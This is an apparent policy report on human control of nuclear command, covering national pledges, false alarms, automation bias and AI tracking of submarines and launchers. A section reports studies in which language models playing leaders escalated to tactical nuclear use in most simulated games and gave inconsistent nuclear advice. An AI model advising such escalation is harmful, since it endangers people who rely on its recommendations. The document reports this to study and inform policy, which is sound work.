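India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, made the Indian promise on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. The official text of his speech (India, 2026) reads "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", but the Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that decisions regarding nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". The Association's wording probably comes from press reports, since the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) used the same words the next day to paraphrase him.

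The paraphrase implies a broader commitment than the official text. "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include raising the alert level, moving warheads or choosing targets, but the official sentence, like the Lima sentence, covers only the decision to use the weapons. The official sentence also excludes the information that reaches Indian leaders and the steps that carry out their order. Misri acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions", but did not say whether India uses it there.

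For other military uses of AI, India calls human judgement and oversight essential. Its domestic framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy has five principles: reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Human control is not among them, so a weapon that chose its own targets could in theory score well on all five.

India is wary of new rules on autonomous weapons, although its recent statements do not reject a treaty outright. It argues that the laws of war already apply fully to these weapons and that states should avoid "stigmatizing" useful technologies. In November 2025 it voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, after voting against a similar one in 2023. Explaining the vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and said that the talks belonged in the CCW. The CCW works by consensus, so India can block any text it opposes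 there.

India also reads the existing law narrowly. It voted for a separate resolution on military AI that month but abstained on two paragraphs. India (2025) gave as its reason that the laws of war govern armed conflict and that it accepts no human rights obligations there. Human rights law generally sets a stricter test for killing than the laws of war do.

India gives up little by making the nuclear promise. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat, in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because politicians keep firm control of the weapons. They also describe India's defence AI industry as at an early stage. The promise supports India's description of itself as a "responsible nuclear weapon State", although the NPT does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state.

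Restrictions on conventional weapons could hurt India more. Its troops clashed with China's in the Galwan Valley in 2020, and it fought a four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025. Patil and Rawat conclude from the use of AI in Ukraine and the Middle East that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity". They also want India to upgrade its nuclear command system so that it can still retaliate after an attack. The official promise would allow AI in that upgrade as long as people made the final decision. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same principle in Misri's speech and in UN resolution 80/23, which India did not vote for.

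### Pakistan

In its reply to UN resolution 79/239 on military AI, Pakistan notes that some states have committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It says it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" this principle.

Pakistan does not say that it will keep its own weapons under such control. The NPT's definition of "nuclear-weapon states" also excludes Pakistan, so on a strict reading it is urging only other states to commit, though it probably means its support to cover its own forces as well. In the same reply, Pakistan proposes that the Conference on Disarmament negotiate a commitment to maintain human control and not to replace human judgement in decisions on nuclear use.

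Pakistan endorsed the outcome document of the 2024 REAIM summit, which uses the broader Western formula of "informing and executing", but India did not. Others drafted that document and it is not binding. India has made a plainer statement than Pakistan about its own weapons.

Pakistan has wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. It now asks for a binding CCW protocol that would prohibit weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war. Either condition would be enough for a ban, whereas China would ban only weapons that have all five features it lists. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the UN Security Council that military AI without meaningful human control should be prohibited, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025).

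The reply gives strategic reasons for these demands without naming India. Pakistan fears that AI will make surveillance look so good that a state gains "a false sense of confidence" and tries to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces first. It also fears that automated responses in a conventional battle could draw in nuclear forces before leaders can intervene. India has a larger economy and larger conventional forces than Pakistan, so limits on autonomous weapons would probably hold India back more.

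Two of Pakistan's other proposals would also directly protect its arsenal: a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems or manipulate their data, and restraint in deploying AI that could initiate pre-emptive strikes. India would benefit too, because Pakistan would have more reason to fire its missiles early if it feared losing them.

Pakistan and India each offer restraint where their own strategy least needs freedom. Pakistan offers it on conventional AI but gives up little on the nuclear side. It has never adopted a no-first-use policy, and it keeps the option of answering an Indian conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Human control affects who makes that decision but leaves the option intact. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first but keeps more freedom to use AI in conventional weapons.

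Pakistan's choice of forum makes early results unlikely. The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, a rule Pakistan values because it protects every member's vital interests, and it has not begun substantive negotiations for many years. Pakistan has long blocked talks there on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. An agreement between India and Pakistan might be easier. They have had an agreement since 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. In their statements, neither government suggests extending it to AI attacks on nuclear command.

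### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea enacted a law on its nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. Under one clause, if an attack endangers the command and control system for those forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" (English version from the state news agency KCNA). The clause is meant to deter South Korea and the United States from trying to disarm the country by killing its leader, Kim Jong Un, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

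The clause could describe a machine, like Russia's Perimeter in the more alarming accounts of it, or a standing order that Kim has approved in advance and officers must carry out without asking anyone. The Korean wording does not settle which is meant, because the adverb *jadongjeogeuro* has the same two senses as "automatically" in English, where a contract can renew automatically without any machine.

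The rest of the law suggests a standing order. The strike must follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and a command organisation of people whom Kim appoints assists him "in the whole course" from decision to execution. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korean affairs, interprets the second provision as a sign that humans remain in the loop. It expects a prepared order to launch whatever weapons are available from chosen sites at assigned targets. The trigger also suggests human involvement, because sensors can register an explosion, but somebody would presumably have to judge whether a command system is "in danger".

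Ankit Panda, an American expert on nuclear policy, suggested a third reading in a Reuters analysis published by The Business Standard as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. He thought the wording might mean that a designated senior official would authorise the strikes if Kim were killed. That official would have some choice, whereas an officer with a standing order would only have to carry it out.

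In May 2026 many news outlets reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require an automatic strike if Kim was killed. Fox News quoted an "updated provision" that repeats the 2022 clause almost word for word. The News International's *North Korea 'will fire nuclear weapon' if Kim is killed* (2026) attributed the wording to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, which dates from 2022 and is separate from the constitution.

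Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, and says he may delegate authority to use them to the nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new articles side by side, and neither mentions an automatic strike. Its commentary says Kim "should" delegate, but its translation of the article and 38 North's account both use "may".

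These details first came from a copy that the South Korean government released in May. North Korea published the full text in November, confirming earlier reports of Kim's stronger authority, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). A South Korean newspaper found that the published text agrees with the copy, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

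Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls it the first North Korean mention of delegating nuclear authority and thinks it may prepare for a more decentralised force. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only made existing plans public, and traces the delegation to the 2022 law. But 38 North's 2022 analysis of that law found nothing to suggest that launch authority would pass to anyone else. The law's quoted clauses support the 2022 analysis, since they describe officials who assist Kim and never say that he may delegate his authority. Article 89 therefore added at least a publicly declared option to delegate, whatever the secret plans already contained.

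"Automatic" is best read as a standing order that people carry out. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a system in which sensors and software launch weapons by themselves. This is only mildly reassuring, because the officers would have no duty to check whether the order still made sense, and the condition for launch is loose. By Yarynich's account, Perimeter requires a nuclear explosion, whereas the North Korean clause requires only danger to the command system, which a conventional missile strike, or perhaps a mistaken report of one, could create.

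Delegating launch authority would restore human judgement to the decision, but a local commander who had lost contact with the capital might know very little about what was happening. Kim has also replaced his senior officers often, which suggests he has little trust in them. If he delegates nothing, an enemy has a strong reason to strike him first, and he has a reason to use his weapons before that happens.

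None of this is a promise of human control. The 2022 law gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, much as French doctrine reserves the decision for the President, but North Korea has never said it would keep AI out of that decision or out of the warnings that inform it. It voted against resolution 80/23. Kim called for AI to be developed for national defence at the ruling party's congress in February 2026, so an order that now depends on officers might later depend on software, and the law's word "automatically" would cover both.

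### Israel

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and says only that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. It would be admitting that they exist if it promised to keep a human in control of their use, so the lack of such a promise is not evidence of how it would use them or whether AI plays any part. Israel has published no nuclear doctrine, and no official text names the person who could order a strike.

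Israel could support human control in general terms without giving up its nuclear ambiguity. Dozens of states without nuclear weapons endorsed the 2024 REAIM document, so endorsing it does not imply having an arsenal. Neither does voting for resolution 80/23, which Israel opposed. Israel's ambiguity explains why it makes no promise about its own weapons, but not why it rejects a general call to all nuclear-armed states.

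Israel comes closest to a commitment on human control over nuclear weapons in its 2025 reply on military AI, which does not mention them. Israel lists some principles that "seem" to be widely shared among states, including that they should operate military AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Read literally, this would include AI in any nuclear force. But Israel presents it as a shared principle and a means of keeping people accountable, which falls well short of a pledge. In the same reply, Israel welcomes the American-led Political Declaration, which it had recently endorsed. That declaration no longer mentioned nuclear weapons, so Israel could join without addressing them.

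Israel is much more explicit about autonomous weapons. In its 2024 reply to resolution 78/241, it says that existing law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict, and that they may even help armies comply with it. It wants the talks to stay in the CCW and to cover only lethal autonomous weapons. It also objects to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, without considering where a commander intends to use it and what role people play in the process.

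Israel's main argument is legal. The laws of war consist of rules such as the ban on attacking civilians. Israel sees control, predictability and reliability as practical matters that may help a commander follow those rules, but not as rules themselves. International law contains no requirement of "human control", which Israel says is "not an end in and of itself". Russia makes a similar objection to these terms, but Israel accepts that human control can be relevant to obeying the law in some circumstances.

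Israel is right that no treaty on the laws of war requires human control, but that is why other states are proposing to add such a rule. Israel's stronger argument, which the United States and Britain also make, is that a ban based on a weapon's capabilities would treat its use over an empty desert and over a city alike. Israel also has an interest in the outcome, since its industry makes the Harpy, which a strict requirement of human control might outlaw.

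## What the nuclear promises cover

Most promises of human control require a person to make the decision to use nuclear weapons but don't specify whether people must also control the steps before and after it. Most of the national promises use one of five wordings. Of these, only "informing and executing" clearly covers the judgement that an attack is under way, the step at which people caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

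The following example applies all five wordings to a single missile warning in the United States, whose timetable is the best known. The AI is hypothetical because no government has described its system in the detail this example needs.

### A warning, minute by minute

Bruce Blair, who publicised Russia's Perimeter system, also published estimates of the American timetable for responding to a missile attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes 15 or less. The warning crew has about three minutes to make a first assessment after sensor data arrive. The President may then have about six minutes to decide, and missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after that. Ronald Reagan complained in his 1990 memoir of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

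The timetable below combines Blair's figures with assumptions about the intervals between them.

| Minute | What people do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing yet | Satellites pick up heat over a Russian missile field, and a model classifies it as an attack with 97% probability |
| 2–5 | The warning crew assesses the alarm | The model's estimate appears on the crew's screens |
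| 5–10 | Officers open an emergency conference, reach the President and brief him | Another model ranks the response options and lists the top three |
| 10–16 | The President picks an option or waits | The ranking changes as ground radars begin to report |
| 16–17 | An officer confirms the President's identity and sends the order | A program drafts the coded message |
| 17–21 | Crews check the code and launch | Guidance software steers the missiles |
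| 30 | Russian warheads land, if there were any | |

The President has less time to decide than it seems from the nine minutes between launch and impact. Warheads from submarines could hit Washington or the command centres much earlier, so a leader who used all nine minutes might lose the means to give an order.

People take part at nearly every stage, but most of them work from software output. The crew has three minutes and a display that may depend on the same software as the estimate. The President sees no sensor data. If the classification is wrong, he can stop the launch only by doubting officers who have no time to explain why they believe it.

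### Which steps each wording reserves for people

In the next table, "yes" means that the wording requires a person to carry out or control the step.

| Wording | Classify the sensor data | Rank the options | Decide | Draft and send the order | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Decision to use" (China and the United States, 2024; India, 2026) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Informing and executing" (Britain, France and the United States, 2022) | Yes, if critical | Yes, if critical | Assumed, since the decision is "sovereign" | Yes, if critical | Yes |
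| "Political control" (Britain, 2022) | No | No | Yes, by the Prime Minister | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but only on political authority |
| "Positive human actions" (US Congress, 2024) | No | No | Assumed, since the decision is the President's | Sending, yes; drafting, unclear | Yes |
| "Decisive role" (Russia, 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

Suppose the military tried to save three minutes by sending the model's classification straight to the emergency conference and giving the warning crew other work. That would break the promise on "informing and executing", because hardly any information matters more to a President than news of incoming missiles. It would probably not break the other four promises, although a critic could argue that people no longer played a "decisive role" if nobody had checked the alarm.

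Suppose next that the software sent the order as soon as the President chose an option, and that the missiles fired without crews. This would breach the promises that mention "executing" and "positive human actions", but not the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on, which would allow a government to automate the whole timetable except the President's choice. Britain's wording is almost as narrow.

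Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in all "critical" actions. This promise is broad but not strict, since they decide for themselves which actions are critical. The ranking of options is the step most likely to fall outside it, because officials could call the list a convenience and point out that the President may always ask for something else. An officer who glances at the model's estimate and passes it on is arguably involved, especially under the looser American wording of May 2026.

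Su and colleagues found that states had yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association called the national promises a "broad but loose consensus". It knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

### Is a human decision at the end enough?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that the US Congress created, recommended in 2021 that states affirm the narrow principle that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). This principle has the same scope as the "decision to use" wording, and there are good reasons not to extend it further.

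Everyone can understand what would break a rule about the final decision, and one identifiable person answers for the result. A leader who can refuse can also stop any earlier error. A rule on how AI informs that decision would be hard to write without banning useful existing tools, because leaders have never checked the sensor data themselves and software has merged that data for decades. The narrow principle is also the only one on which the United States and China have agreed.

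Critics reply that AI could weaken a leader's control over a decision even if the leader still makes it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He expects AI to shorten the time for judgement and to give commanders under pressure a set of responses that omits more creative ones. In a July speech, published by the Arms Control Association, he added that speed could weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

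In the worked case, the President hears three options. Waiting for the ground radars might be the wisest course, but if the model ranks it fourth, the President may not hear about it. The ranking depends on the goals the developers gave the model, such as limiting damage to American cities or preserving the land-based missiles, and the President is unlikely to know how the model weighs these goals.

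Adaptive targeting would change the President's menu of options while the missiles were in flight, and no one could review the new menu before the President saw it. Defenders of the narrow principle can answer that presidents have always chosen from menus that other people wrote, but planners wrote those menus in peacetime, and lawyers and commanders had months to criticise them.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in 2025 that AI which merges many sources into one picture may "create false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' decisions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance whom Su and colleagues quote, argued that if nobody can see how a system reached its conclusion, people will doubt it in an emergency, just when they have to decide whether to rely on it.

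The disagreement is therefore about the role of the people between the sensors and the leader. If they can still notice an error and have time to report it, a promise about the final decision may be enough in practice, because the leader will hear their doubts. If software has replaced them, or if they only pass on its output, the leader's right to refuse is a much weaker safeguard.

### Three false alarms

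On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American warning centre in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data for an exercise into the live computer. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and the President's emergency command plane had left without him.

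On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The sensors once more showed no attack, and officers called off the alert. The false alarm recurred three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap chip in a communications computer, which had been putting random digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

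The Soviet case, in the early hours of 26 September 1983, was harder. A new satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm before he could be sure. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed a launch. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered as the heat of missiles. Petrov later said the odds that he was right had been about even.

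Officers stopped all three alarms before any leader had to decide. A promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons would not keep humans doing the work those officers did, and neither would a promise of "political control" or "positive human actions". The wording on "informing" would, if the governments that use it treat assessment as critical.

A person caused the 1979 alarm, so the alarms do not show that people are always the safeguard. The American officers also relied on a second, independent source of evidence, and would have known much less without it. Petrov needed a view of how wars start, which a model trained on sensor readings would lack unless its designers supplied it. But a better classifier might have recognised the sunlight on clouds and raised no alarm.

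### Do people overrule a machine?

An officer like Petrov helps only if he is willing to contradict the machine, and experiments on automation bias test that willingness. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

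In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The rate measures reliance on the machine, not error, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. Participants also had reason to want help, since they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing.

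Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as AI background and practice scores.

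Cadets rejected the algorithm's correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had included every easy round with an algorithm, even those in which the participant already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues also say that the measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their first answers.

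The results carry over to serving officers only in part. They make it plausible that training reduces blind acceptance of a machine's errors, but the percentages themselves say little about a warning centre, for several reasons:

- The cadets were volunteers from one course who earned a small amount of course credit, and a mistake cost them nothing. The researchers have yet to test mid-career officers.
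- A cadet could look at the aircraft. A warning officer cannot look at the missile and depends on other sensors, which the same software may already have processed.
- The test could not detect errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In missile warning, that would mean an attack that nobody noticed.
- Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A very good missile classifier might therefore be the hardest to overrule on the day it failed.

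Trained crews have made both kinds of mistake in combat. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' practice was to leave the system in its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under stress.

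A president, not an officer, makes the final decision and may never have handled warning data before the alarm. The civilian results are therefore arguably more relevant to that step, although a survey about aircraft silhouettes is a weak guide to how either would decide.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Developers have less data for the step that ranks nuclear options. Su and colleagues say that the shortage of data on nuclear crises pushes developers towards large language models, which learn from text. No state is known to use one to rank nuclear options, but researchers have begun to test how these models behave in simulated crises.

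In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented nations in a simulated 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to war. All the models escalated at first, some suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to the set-up substantially reduced escalation in a rerun of that war game. The way a military sets up a model may therefore affect escalation as much as its choice of model.

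In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side could announce one action and carry out another.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

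GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a time limit and in every game with one. A missile warning leaves very little time to decide, so a model that looked cautious in testing without a deadline might rank the options differently in minute eight of the worked case. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change.

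King's College London's announcement of the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the 95% figure for nuclear threats. In the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and tactical nuclear weapons were also used in 95%, so the announcement understated the result.

The broadest test so far points to more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nuclear use alone stayed below 2%.

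These numbers conflict with Payne's less than they seem to. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted games, each with about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably reflects the pressure of facing an opponent who strikes back.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for a tool that ranks options. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. In the worked case, an officer who ran the ranking twice might see a nuclear strike ranked first one time and a conventional strike the next. A military could set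 the model to give the same answer every time, but that would only hide the uncertainty.

A model can answer consistently without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Details that should matter less also changed the answers. On average, the models gave nuclear answers 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, and they do not call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

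Some AI models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). The paper describes a game that varied only the language. Nine models each received the same history of nine rounds between two invented nations, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and then chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10.

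These studies tested commercial models, so none of them shows what a military system would do. Jensen and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the versions they tested. They collected no human answers, so nobody knows whether experts facing the same 76 scenarios would threaten nuclear force less often. Payne's invented states and victory conditions may have encouraged aggression. But the studies give reason to doubt that one list from one run of a model is a sound basis for a President's choice, and only the promise on "informing" would require anyone to check that list.

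### Fewer false alarms and more time

AI could also make warning systems safer. Su and colleagues note that it can process large amounts of real-time data faster, potentially giving leaders more time to respond. A model that could recognise sunlight on clouds might have spared Petrov from having to decide whether the alarm was real, and a program that spotted impossible numbers might have detected the faulty chip in 1980.

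The size of the benefit depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose that one in 100,000 suspicious signals comes from an attack, and that a sensor raises an alarm for 99.9% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless signals. About 99 in 100 alarms would be false, because harmless signals are far more common. If AI cut the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, about 91 in 100 alarms would be false. This is a real gain, but an officer should still doubt the alarm.

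Requiring a second, independent sensor with the original error rates reduces the share of false alarms far more. Both sensors would have to be wrong at once, and only about 9 in 100 alarms from both would be false. The American two-sensor rule already uses this principle. AI could strengthen the check by improving each sensor separately. But if a single model merged their data, one flaw in it could corrupt both sources at once, and officers would lose the comparison that let them recognize the false alarm in 1979.

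The argument about time has a similar weakness. If software cut the assessment from three minutes to one and prepared the coded message instantly, the President in the worked case could have nine minutes instead of six. But two of those extra minutes would come from the time the warning crew has to find out whether the attack is real. Commanders might also use the saved time to act faster, as Kimball fears.

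Governments can gain much more time by changing their response plans than by using software. Britain keeps its submarines at several days' notice to fire, and Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Software cannot give a leader days, but a government that refuses to change its plans could still use it.

### What commanders say they will automate

American commanders have announced uses of AI that belong mainly to the first half of the timetable. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, linked the command's existing use of AI to the Pentagon's effort to build an "AI-first" workforce in testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2026, and neither commander proposed letting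 a machine order a launch.

Russia and China have said less about AI in their nuclear forces.

The American plans are compatible with every promise in the comparison table, as long as an officer still judges the results. But they apply AI to assessment, which most of the promises don't cover. A government that promised only to keep the decision in human hands could fully automate assessment without breaking its promise. The United States could do so only by relying on the looser reading of its 2026 text.

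Kimball proposes more specific limits. AI that helps with early warning would have to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and nobody could use AI to choose targets for war plans or to re-target weapons during a nuclear conflict. An automatic barrier would also have to stop any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. In the worked case, these limits would allow the model that classifies the heat signals but rule out software that re-ranks nuclear targets during the exchange. The warning crew would still have only three minutes to decide whether the model was right, because the limits would not lengthen the assessment.

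## How AI in conventional forces affects nuclear weapons

Each state's promise of human control over nuclear weapons covers only its own weapons. It does not limit what that state's conventional forces may do to another state's nuclear missiles, warning radars or command posts. Conventional attacks on those targets fall under the looser standards for AI in conventional war.

The strict nuclear standard and the looser conventional one are easy to separate in written policy because they govern different orders. They are harder to separate in a war, when conventional forces may hunt a rival's nuclear missiles, hit radars that also warn of nuclear attack, or fire missiles that could be carrying either kind of warhead. Humans could then keep full control of a nuclear decision and still make it sooner, and with worse information, than they otherwise would have.

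### Finding missile submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines protect that ability best because they are hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, and ocean noise helps hide the little sound that modern submarines make. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide.

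Those who expect AI to change this think machine learning could combine sonar with many weak signals, which underwater drones could then follow up. For example, a steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake that radar satellites can pick up. David Stupples, who teaches at City St George's in London, predicts in an article published by the university that submarines will "no longer move unseen". Asia Times reports that he thinks this could happen in the mid-2030s. It also reports that Chinese articles credit an AI system with cutting enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%.

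Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to cut the cost of designing and building military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. He argues that a state with a large lead in AI could then afford enough radar satellites to watch every ocean, laser satellites that detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and drones to follow whatever the satellites found. A rival without comparable AI could not build countermeasures as cheaply.

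The most recent technical work is more doubtful. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and that the gain is modest. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades "highly unlikely". Stefanick gives some of the reasons:

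- An algorithm tuned to catch fainter sounds also raises more false alarms.
- An enemy can add jamming and decoys to the noise.
- Sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant oceans, so new technology will probably help a navy protect its own submarines before it helps anyone hunt them.

Ocean warming also helps submarines stay hidden. Modelling in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) shows that it is shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most areas.

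Even the Chinese figure of 5% would leave a large fleet with some deterrent. If ten American submarines were at sea and each independently had a 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40%. One might be enough, since each can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Britain and France may each have only one missile submarine at sea, with a 5% chance of surviving. The calculation overstates the large fleet's chance, because a method that found one submarine might well find all ten.

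For now, the evidence suggests that submarines can still avoid being tracked. Tracking is the weakest step in Pimpale's forecast, because satellites would give only glimpses and drones would have to follow every submarine at once. The French research institute Ifri (2026) describes the move from automation to real autonomy underwater as still in its infancy. But AI has been improving quickly, so forecasts for the next several decades deserve less confidence than forecasts for the next few years.

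### Finding mobile launchers

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks, which move and hide to avoid attack. AI is more likely to help find these than missiles at sea because satellites can see trucks. In the same interview, Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and pictures of them can be used to train an algorithm. The Pentagon has had a secret AI programme to track launchers in North Korea and elsewhere since at least 2018, according to DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*.

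Fast image analysis matters because a launcher keeps moving after a satellite photographs it. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the image is 30 minutes old when the attacker fires, and the warhead takes 10 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 27 kilometres, an area of about 2,200 square kilometres. If software cut the 30-minute delay to one minute, the area would shrink to about 170 square kilometres, and the attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover it. Both areas would be smaller if the launcher had to stay on roads.

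The same arithmetic also helps the defender, because a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, says defenders could also use netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on satellites. Chinese companies already sell camouflage that hides a vehicle's radar, infrared and visual signatures, as well as inflatable full-scale decoys of radar vehicles with moving parts, according to Defense One (2025). Analysts were studying how well mobile launchers could hide before modern AI. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could track China's launchers persistently, but concluded that the American arsenal was so large that their survival was still not guaranteed.

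AI will therefore probably increase the share of launchers that a first strike could destroy, but not guarantee that it destroys them all. That uncertainty protects China and Russia, which also have silos and submarines. North Korea has fewer weapons and could lose fewer of them before it was unable to retaliate.

### The pressure to fire early

A state's fear that a rival might be able to find its missiles is enough, even without proof, to change how it plans to use them. Su and colleagues write that a government can respond by building more weapons and spreading them out, or by planning to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads land.

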